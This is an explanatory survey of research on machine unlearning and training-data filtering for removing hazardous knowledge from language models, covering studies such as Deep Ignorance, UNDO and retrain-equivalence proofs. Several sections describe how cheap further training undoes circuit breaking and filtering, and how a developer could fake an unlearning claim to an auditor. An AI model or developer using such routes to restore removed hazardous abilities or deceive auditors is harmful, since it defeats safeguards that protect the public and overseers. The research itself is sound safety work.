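Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They trained four language models on these facts and used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. They scored each method on recall, the share of the facts it needed to remove that it did remove, and accuracy, the share of all the other facts that it left alone. There are often several sets of facts whose removal would block a deduction, so they calculated recall for the set that the method came closest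 to removing completely.

Gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse, could remove a target fact by itself with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning was much harder, because blocking every route to one relationship could mean removing more than ten facts. No method, on any of the models, removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. The best result came from gradient ascent on a model with seven billion weights, which kept only 77% of the other facts when it reached the 80% removal mark, a heavy loss for removing one fact about one family. Facts about other family relationships were lost more often than birthplaces and jobs, presumably because they were more like the target.

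These results concern what a person could deduce from a model's answers. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the models themselves deduced that Wyatt is Camila's child. Their standard is reasonable for safety, since a user can ask two questions and combine the answers.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions whose answers depend on the removed fact. For example, if a model should no longer reveal that a man named Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. They wrote questions of six logical types, including chains like this one and questions that require reasoning backwards from something that isn't true. They then tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights.

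Qian and colleagues measured how much of the original model's accuracy each method removed, and the results varied widely with the type of question. A recent method called PALU cut a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on direct questions by 80%, but had no effect on its accuracy on questions that required backwards reasoning. Gradient ascent on the smallest model cut accuracy more on backwards questions (89%) than on direct ones (72%). Unlearning sometimes improved a model's accuracy on a type of question. They conclude that testers who use only direct questions and simple chains can substantially overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

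The benchmark is good at detecting superficial unlearning, but it is less useful for testing whether a model can infer a removed fact from what remains. A model could still answer "Europe" without working it out from other facts, because it may have kept the fact about France in a form that direct questions don't elicit, or it may have guessed from the name.

### From a family tree to a procedure

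Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that even after successful unlearning, a model may reconstruct an ability in chemistry or computer security by recombining harmless knowledge. They distinguish knowledge, typically localised information such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact, possibly across several fields. Such a capability has no clear set of training examples to delete, so they consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning.

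The claim that a retrained model may reconstruct what was left out rests on reasoning, with no reported measurement of a model doing so. In the experiments cited, further training brought back supposedly removed knowledge, which suggests that the unlearning methods had only suppressed it. The inference objection is different because it supposes that the ability comes back even after perfect removal.

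The experiments on scattered clues support part of this reasoning by showing that models can combine information from many documents. But GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris when it identified City 50337, so it only had to attach a new label. A model that had never trained on a dangerous procedure would have to construct something new. Treutlein and colleagues partly addressed this by testing functions the model was unlikely to have seen in training, such as adding 883 to a number. The model still did well, although adding 883 is only one short rule.

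None of these researchers asked a model to reconstruct a long procedure, so their results don't show whether a model that can deduce a missing fact can also rebuild a missing ability. Researchers could study this with a harmless skill by removing every description of how to inspect a beehive from a training set, keeping everything about insects, wood and smoke, and asking experienced beekeepers to grade the retrained model's instructions. Tests of models trained on filtered data are closer to this experiment than puzzles about cities are.

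The length of a procedure matters because each step is another chance for error. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the model works out each one correctly 56% of the time, as GPT-3.5 did with the cities. If the steps are independent, it gets all ten right in about 0.3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it gets them all right in about 60%. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore make a nearly useless model useful for reconstruction. Real steps aren't independent, though, and a user who can recognise a wrong step can ask again. Some steps may also depend on arbitrary details that the model can't work out from anything else it knows.

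These experiments could understate or overstate what a retrained model would infer. Treutlein and colleagues didn't let the models reason step by step, but a user normally can, so a retrained model that holds the premises might reach the conclusion while answering even if it never did so in training. But real training data would rarely supply thousands of tidy clues to each missing fact. The objection is therefore logically sound and has support for small facts, but it is uncertain how well it applies to complex dangerous abilities.

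### The cost of removing the premises

A developer could also remove the remaining premises. In the tiger example, that means removing knowledge of stripes, and then the model can no longer recognise a zebra. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model that helps with school chemistry essays needs much of the basic knowledge that dangerous chemistry also uses. As an alternative, they call for research on limiting the model's ability to reason about certain subjects, whatever the prompt contains.

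*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures what two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, lose when the premises that imply a forgotten fact are also removed. It uses relationships from the Harry Potter books. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can recover the fact if it still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

The DUMIC method first searches for chains of facts that lead to the target. It asks the model about the people involved and also decodes names from the model's internal activity that its answers leave out. It then discards chains that don't imply the target. Finally, it gives each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, and looks for the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks all the remaining chains. For example, if six chains all include the fact that Arthur is Ginny's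 father, removing that fact breaks all six.

For each model, the researchers chose 100 relationships and compared removing only the targets, removing the targets and the facts DUMIC selected, and removing the targets and every supporting fact the search had found. The results below are for gradient ascent. The chain score ranges from 0 (the supporting chains are as strong as before) to 1 (all are broken). The columns on nearby facts give the share of related questions the model answered the same way as before.

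| What they removed | Qwen: chain score | Qwen: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma: chain score | Gemma: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma: reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

Removing all the supporting facts broke every chain in Gemma, but it also badly damaged the model. Gemma no longer gave any of its earlier answers about nearby facts, and its score on a reasoning test fell from 81% to zero. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 76% to 74%. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge checks for side effects with that test alone, and a developer who did the same here would have missed the damage.

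Another unlearning method, SimNPO, avoided the collapse when used to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma. It gave a chain score of 0.81, left 79% of nearby answers unchanged and lowered the reasoning score to 71%. DUMIC's more selective removal usually did less harm but left more of the chains intact.

DUMIC worked less well when there were more facts to remove. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen with 50, 100 and 200 targets, the average chain score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and then to 0.73. They suggest that the search may have missed more of the supporting chains for the extra targets. Even for the 100 targets in Gemma, the search found 1,376 chains, fewer than half of the 2,794 in a map of relationships the researchers built from the books. A developer removing a dangerous topic would probably have far more than 200 facts to remove and no complete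 set of books to check the search against. These scores, like those for the fictitious families, measure how much of the supporting knowledge remains, not how often the model uses it to work out the target.

Some of the knowledge lost in this way may be useful for safety. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations. Keeping the premises and blocking the conclusion is also difficult. Shumailov and colleagues expect developers to need filters on prompts and answers even after perfect unlearning, but whether a question is harmful often depends on its context. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter blocking pictures of Spiderman has probably learned what he looks like, so the product as a whole still contains that knowledge even if the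 developer has removed it from the image generator.

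## What does a model trained without hazardous text still lack?

Developers can search the data for documents on a dangerous topic and remove the ones they find before training. Models trained from scratch on filtered data are the closest anyone has come to a topic-level reference, so they show what an unlearning method would gain by matching one.

### Training a model without a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, most of them without text on dual-use biology, which can serve either medicine or misuse. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from a collection of about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more academic writing and worked questions and answers.

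The filter combined a keyword list with a classifier. A language model built the list by picking out specialised terms from about 15,000 papers on the topic, which the researchers behind the WMDP benchmark had collected. The final list had 6,178 terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of them, so they went straight into the training data. The classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then judge whether the flagged documents were really on the topic.

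The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the later mixture, removing only 4.96% of it. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw some documents more than once. Even when the classifier checked both sets of data, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

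The result differs from a true topic-level reference because the filter misses some documents on the topic and removes many that aren't. When O'Brien and colleagues tried the keyword list on labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the topic, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was on the topic. If a list for beekeeping worked equally well, it would catch 4,900 of the 5,000 documents, miss 100, and also remove thousands of documents about gardening or honey cake. On ordinary web text, an even larger share of the flagged documents is probably off the topic, because hazardous papers are much rarer there than in the test. The researchers preferred to remove too much, though a version of the filter with a stricter classifier removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

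### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP's 1,273 four-option biology questions. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. They dropped those 405 and kept the other 868 as a multiple-choice test. They also wrote a completion test, in which the model never sees the four answers together. They measured the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

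| Model | Multiple-choice test | Completion test | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead could come from shortcuts that survived the pruning, from documents that the filter missed, or from ordinary biology that lets a model work out some of the answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show how much a retrained model infers. O'Brien and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower because filtering had left them unused to multiple-choice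 questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by about two points.

The general tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. Filtering had little effect on the scores. The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it.

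### Further training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep training it. Further training can also show whether a model lacks knowledge or is suppressing it, which the scores above can't. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice test and slightly higher on the completion test.

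Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text soon disabled the safeguard in the circuit-broken model but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the specialised answers, so it must have held them all along, while the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover.

Further training on papers about the removed topic is a harder test. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens), more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. The one exception came when the researchers altered the models' internal activity directly, which raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

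Adding documents full of invented biology to the later training mixture gave no clear benefit over only leaving out the hazardous text. Training on these false documents often raised scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because it made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

A model that lacks a topic can still learn it, as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good documents to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material.

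### The same answers from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on perfectly filtered data as its benchmark and calls it an oracle. Perfect filtering is possible when researchers build the training data themselves. In one setting, the original model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle trained on the English alone. In the other, the original model learned all four arithmetic operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. The language models were tiny, with 100 million weights.

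Lee and colleagues first tested whether copying the oracle's outputs is enough. They used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. One copy started from the original model, which knew Korean, and another started from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly on Korean and English text. The researchers then trained both copies and the oracle on Korean. The copy that started from the original model learned the language much faster than the oracle, while the copy that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

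A model can therefore give the same answers as a retrained model and still hold knowledge the retrained model never learned. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to a retrained model to be measured over weights or over behaviour, but the choice matters a great deal for dangerous knowledge. The classical definition, applied to weights, covers knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. For example, the set R in that definition can be "all models that regain Korean within 100 steps of further training". If 1% of retrained models belong to this set, then with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models can. An unlearned model that met the definition would be as hard to teach again as a retrained one, whatever training anyone tried.

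The best argument for keeping retraining as the target for safety is that, in both groups' experiments, models that had never learned a topic acquired it more slowly than models that had learned it and then stopped showing it. An unlearned model whose weights matched those of a topic-level reference would also be slower to relearn the topic.

Lee and colleagues tried to get the advantage without filtering the training data. They start with an ordinary unlearning method, which needs only a small set of labelled examples and makes the model behave as if it lacked the topic. They then damage all of its weights:

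θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed is the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, and α and β are settings the developer can trade off against each other. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. When α and β are both 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. Finally, the damaged model trains on unlabelled text to reproduce the outputs of the suppressed model, until it has recovered at least 95% of its useful performance. Those outputs contain little of the unwanted topic, so this training restores the useful abilities but mostly not the unwanted ones. The method is called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

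More damage made the model harder to teach again but also took longer to repair. According to Lee and colleagues, the strongest setting matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the oracle's computation and with labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Both figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments. The computation figure compares training steps with those needed to train a fresh model on filtered data, and it leaves out the training of the original model. Few labels were needed because only the ordinary unlearning step uses them.

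Lee and colleagues had no oracle for their more realistic trial, which used the WMDP questions and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning than ordinary unlearning did, but it also lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair. They could train the damaged model on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the other settings. Nobody has yet shown that the method matches a filtered model on hazardous knowledge, or what doing so would require.

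### Does the gap close as models grow?

Two studies from 2026 found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. If larger models are better at working out what is missing, filtering should have less effect on them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For some models, they removed whole documents about medicine from the training data. For others, they kept the documents but removed only the medical words and phrases, or let the model read those words without learning to predict them. Removing only the words reduced ability in medicine by the same amount with less damage to biology, because a mostly non-medical document can contain a few medical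 sentences.

The largest models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and in the humanities didn't noticeably change, although removing words slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford also worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered models did. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the largest model with medical words removed, and about 1/30 of that used to train the largest model with medical documents removed. Both gaps widened with each increase in model size.

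This is close to the beekeeping experiment that would test the inference objection. The filtered models kept a great deal of biology but could not infer enough medicine from it to pass an exam. However, the exams tested what the models knew outright, and the models were so small that they may have lacked the reasoning a much larger model would use to work out medicine from biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from sentences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights, and some were trained without viral proteins. On one standard prediction task, increasing model size helped these filtered models only 36% as much as it helped unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Leaving out only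 some virus families made the models worse mainly on those families. Learning about one family therefore helped little with another, which is some evidence that these models don't easily fill such gaps by inference.

Further training on the missing sequences, however, restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computation cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in the Deep Ignorance models would also cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable documents. They conclude that filtering needs to be combined with limits on who can get the models or the data.

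The two studies disagree about how protection changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less further training to recover, as a share of the original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. Filtering still held up better than unlearning in the medical experiment. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical words removed needed about 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. A model trained with whole documents filtered out needed only about 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model.

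Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still recognise what it should refuse. They trained models to decline medical questions and answer others. Models whose training data had medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. This is probably because such a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions about one removed subject while answering questions about another.

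### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies, as the argument about ununlearning implies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models answered the questions first alone, then with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made a model less able to use the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination of defenses was still effective when a model was trained further and then given the abstract with the questions.

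How much this matters depends on who has to find the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can retrieve the information for the model, a person could use the same tool directly. The model would then add little beyond reading and explaining. They also see an advantage for developers who keep their weights private. Such a developer could give trusted researchers a database of dual-use material to use with a filtered model, and withhold the database from everyone else.

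Filtering also seems better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into bad behaviour than an unfiltered version, and some kinds of prompt elicited bad behaviour from it more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a technical fact from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise information and can arise from almost any text.

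### Limits of the evidence and of the filters

These models are all small, with at most 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. On their multiple-choice test, that model scored about 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable model from Meta, scored 64.6%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial model. The WMDP questions are also only a proxy for dangerous ability.

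A filter needs a definition of the topic before it can find anything, so developers again have to decide where the topic's boundary lies. Filters also make mistakes, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) explains that developers must therefore either let some dangerous text through or remove text that is useful for other purposes. To avoid this tradeoff, the paper proposes steering what a model learns about a topic into a reserved part of its weights, then erasing that part. In a test on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted topic, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

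A model can learn a surprising amount from the little text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, accepts that filtering works against some unwanted capabilities but lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to using it on very large collections.

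### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filter worked.

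The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is no more encouraging. It states that Beam's developers removed duplicate text, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal data before training, and it describes filters aimed at individual harms as something for future training data.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about which topics they tried to leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. For most commercial language models, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model comes to a topic-level reference.

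## Can unlearning reach the retrained model, and can anyone check that it has?

A developer can filter data only before training. If a problem is found later, the developer has the trained model, a list of documents to remove and often nothing else. Two groups have recently shown that the model and the list may not contain enough information to reach the retrained model. An older result shows that outsiders may also be unable to check whether a developer has reached it.

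### Why the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls an unlearning method "local" if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient shows how a model's error on some examples would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, is local, as are Negative Preference Optimization and its variant SimNPO. These methods need little compute because the amount doesn't grow with the retained data, which can run to trillions of tokens.

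Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then refusals. The order of the stages affects the final weights, but a local unlearning method doesn't account for it.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a bag of fruit from two weights, the price of an apple and the price of a pear. Both start at zero. The model trains on two receipts, one per stage. One is for an apple at 24 cents, and the other is for an apple and a pear at 66 cents. Each stage corrects only part of the error, which keeps the weights near their earlier values. A receipt for one fruit moves that fruit's weight by half the error, and a receipt for two moves each weight by a third of the error.

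Training on the apple receipt first sets the apple price to 12 cents. The model then predicts 12 cents for the second receipt, which is 54 cents too low, so both prices rise by 18, to 30 for an apple and 18 for a pear. In the opposite order, training first sets both prices to 22 cents and then raises the apple price to 23.

Now someone withdraws the apple receipt. A model retrained on only the other receipt predicts 22 cents for each fruit, whichever order the developer used before. Gradient ascent starts from the finished model and, at the step size chosen here, doubles the error on the apple receipt at each step.

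| Predicted price of an apple | Apple receipt first | Apple receipt last |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 30 | 23 |
| After 1 step of gradient ascent | 36 | 22 |
| After 2 steps | 48 | 20 |
| After 3 steps | 72 | 16 |
| Retrained model | 22 | 22 |

One step of gradient ascent turns the second model into exactly the retrained model. The same step moves the first model further from it, because the first model's apple price was already above 24 cents and the step raises it. The gap between the two models doubles with each step, from 7 cents to 14, 28 and 56.

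Yu and colleagues prove that this happens in general for linear models with more weights than the data can pin down. They train two such models in two stages, in opposite orders, and apply the same gradient ascent to both. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on new data is at least:

C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the initial gap between the models. In the fruit example ρ is 1, so the squared difference quadruples with each step. The two models eventually become too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model.

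The proof covers only linear models after enough steps of gradient ascent. Developers avoid running gradient ascent for long because it ruins the model. A developer who knew the training order could also treat the two models differently.

### The same effect in language models

Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether language models diverge within the few steps that people use in practice. They took five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion weights, and trained each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe questions. They made four versions of each model by putting the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three stages in the same order. Then they applied one pass of the same unlearning method to the refusals. (A safety developer would want to keep the refusals.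 The researchers chose them because they are a realistic training stage.)

The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a set of refusal phrases in two of the models.

| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 |

The negative number means that refusals became more likely after unlearning. Side effects also varied between training orders. In Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 14B, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20% from one order to another. In two of the Llama models, versions that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning.

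Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last. Yu and colleagues report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, though their scores show two. They repeated the experiment on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, and the results varied little between seeds for the first few steps.

The experiments included no comparison with a retrained model, so they can't show how far each model was from the target. But removing the refusals leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions should end up like the same retrained model. They can't all be close to it if they are far from each other.

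Training order also affected whether forgetting extended to rewordings. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two differently worded compliant replies to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six training orders, the two in which the model had learned the targeted wording first.

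Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can guarantee a match with retraining if it ignores the model's history and is local, meaning it uses only the forget set. Their result doesn't cover methods that use retained data, change how the original model was trained or come with a formal certificate. The method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark also trains on harmless text, so it isn't strictly local.

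### Different data, the same model

In "forget-only" unlearning, a method receives only the trained model and the forget set, and may do any computation with them. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that sometimes no such method can match the retrained model.

One of their examples is a model that learns a cut-off on a line. Suppose two theme parks train models on records of children's heights and whether staff let them onto a ride. Each model sets its cut-off halfway between the heights of the tallest child turned away and the shortest child admitted.

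| | Turned away | Admitted | Cut-off | Cut-off after retraining without the 110 cm record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First park | 100 cm | 110 cm, 112 cm | 105 cm | 106 cm |
| Second park | 100 cm | 110 cm, 150 cm | 105 cm | 125 cm |

The parents of the 110 cm child withdraw the child's record. In both parks, the unlearning method receives a cut-off of 105 cm and a request to delete an admitted child of 110 cm. Because these inputs are identical, the method has to treat the two parks alike, but matching retraining requires a cut-off of 106 cm in one and 125 cm in the other. The midpoint, 115.5 cm, would be wrong by 9.5 cm in both.

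The problem gets worse as more datasets share the same model. Suppose 100 parks have the same cut-off, and each needs a clearly different one after the deletion. Even a method that chooses at random must divide its probability among the 100 right answers, so at least one of them gets no more than 1%. If both procedures add a little random noise to their results, retraining gives that answer almost every time, so the ratio e^ε must be at least about 100 and ε at least 4.6. (Radić and colleagues measure the difference with a close relative of the classical ε.) For support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, deleting one example can leave the retrained models arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed ε holds for every dataset.

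A park could avoid the problem by storing every child's height in the model and recomputing the cut-off after each deletion. Radić and colleagues calculate the minimum a model has to store. In their version, the cut-off is the smallest admitted value. Once that value is deleted, the second smallest sets the cut-off, then the third, so the model has to store them all. With n records spread over N possible values, an ordinary model contains log(N/n) bits of information about its training data. A model that can handle any request to delete up to m records needs about m·log(N/n) bits, assuming that unlearning is nearly exact. With 1,024,000 possible values and 1,000 records, that is 10 bits for the ordinary model and about 1,000 for one that can handle 100 deletions.

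Sometimes an ordinary trained model doesn't contain the information needed to work out what retraining would produce. Radić and colleagues show this with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weights while keeping them small. In a model that scores products from likes (+1) and dislikes (−1), a product with one of each and a product with three of each both score 0. With a typical setting, deleting one like should lower the first score to −0.5 and the second to about −0.17. Because both products start at 0, the original score isn't enough to determine the correct new one.

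A model built for forget-only deletion therefore has to store more information about everyone in its training data, including people who never ask for their data to be deleted. Forget-only unlearning can still work if the deletion barely changes the model, or if the method has a good substitute for the retained data. Large neural networks already memorise some of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memorised data.

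A company with its own training data may use forget-only methods to save money, but someone who has downloaded a published model usually has to use them.

### Who could check?

Suppose a company says it has deleted a record and gives an auditor the new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the auditor can't tell from the weights whether this is true, because training might produce the same weights with or without the record.

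Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves each weight by the average of the changes computed from those examples. If one record gives an increase of 4 and its companion gives no change, the weight rises by 2. Two other examples that give increases of 1 and 3 have the same effect. A developer who finds such a replacement for every batch that included the record can describe a training run that never used it and ends with the same weights. Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist for the usual way of training neural networks, up to a small error at each step.

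An auditor could ask for a log of the training run, with the saved weights and the batch used at each step, and recompute the steps. Jia, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped design such logs to catch people who steal a finished model, since a thief would have to invent the whole log. But an owner who wants to fake the removal of a record already has a genuine log and only needs to alter the steps that used that record.

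Thudi and colleagues conclude that the definition behind approximate unlearning is incorrect, because a company could satisfy it without changing the model. They argue that a claim to have unlearned is a claim about the procedure, so an auditor has to check the procedure. Even when a method has a mathematical guarantee, someone needs to verify that the company ran it. They suggest verifiable computation, a set of techniques for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly.

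Their criticism is strongest against definitions that ask only whether one set of weights could have come from the retained data. The definition with ε and δ compares how often retraining and unlearning produce each kind of model. If 30% of the original models recite a private letter and no retrained model does, leaving the model unchanged fails this test, even if some retraining run could have reached the same weights. Thudi and colleagues respond that a developer could also choose how often to use each replacement batch, so that the frequencies match. But that means designing the retraining procedure around the deleted record, which the definition prevents if the developer has to fix the procedure before the deletion request arrives.

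*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests unlearning procedures rather than single models. In one experiment, the researchers set aside 4,500 images, trained a small image classifier on a random half of them plus the retained data, and then unlearned that half. An auditor used the unlearned model to guess whether each of 3,000 images had been in the training data. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor would be right about half the time. The researchers used 50 practice runs and 10 scored runs, and converted the auditor's success into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

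Further training on the retained data alone gave a bound of 81.5, and gradient ascent followed by such training gave 79.5. At these values, the guarantee is meaningless. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method with a mathematical certificate, which assumes that the error has a bowl-like shape. This isn't true of neural networks.

Audits of two methods whose certificates do apply to neural networks produced very small lower bounds on ε, but a small lower bound can't prove that a method works. For one method, the bound stayed near zero even when the researchers loosened the certified ε to 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method forgets far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit is too weak to detect what the method failed to forget. The audit also needs dozens of training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

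*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions tied to a retrained model as "generally not auditable". It instead proposes a statistical condition on a model's outputs that a tester can check without a retrained model.

### When the standard is right but out of reach

Defenders of the standard can reply that a definition may be correct even if meeting it is expensive or impossible. Yoon and colleagues make this argument about cost. The two impossibility results don't refute this reply, because both use the retrained model as the right answer. For example, the correct apple price after the deletion is 22 cents, and the theorem shows only that gradient ascent can fail to reach it.

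The reply works well when a developer has the retained data and can plan ahead. Bourtoule and colleagues, for instance, split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Saving copies of the model during training also helps, especially if the disputed data came late. In the fruit example, a developer who trained on the apple receipt last could go back to the copy saved just before it, which is exactly the retrained model. If the apple receipt came first, the developer would have to repeat all the later training.

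The reply also works when a person asks a company to delete her record. If the company can't match retraining, it should tell her so, because a looser definition would let it claim a deletion it hadn't carried out.

The standard works much less well for a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model and has to decide what to do this month. Suppose the developer has tried two unlearning methods and can't afford to retrain. By this standard, the better result is the one closer to the retrained model, but nobody knows what that model would be like. The developer can cite the standard as a reason not to claim that the data is gone, but can't use it to choose between the two models or decide whether either is safe enough to release.

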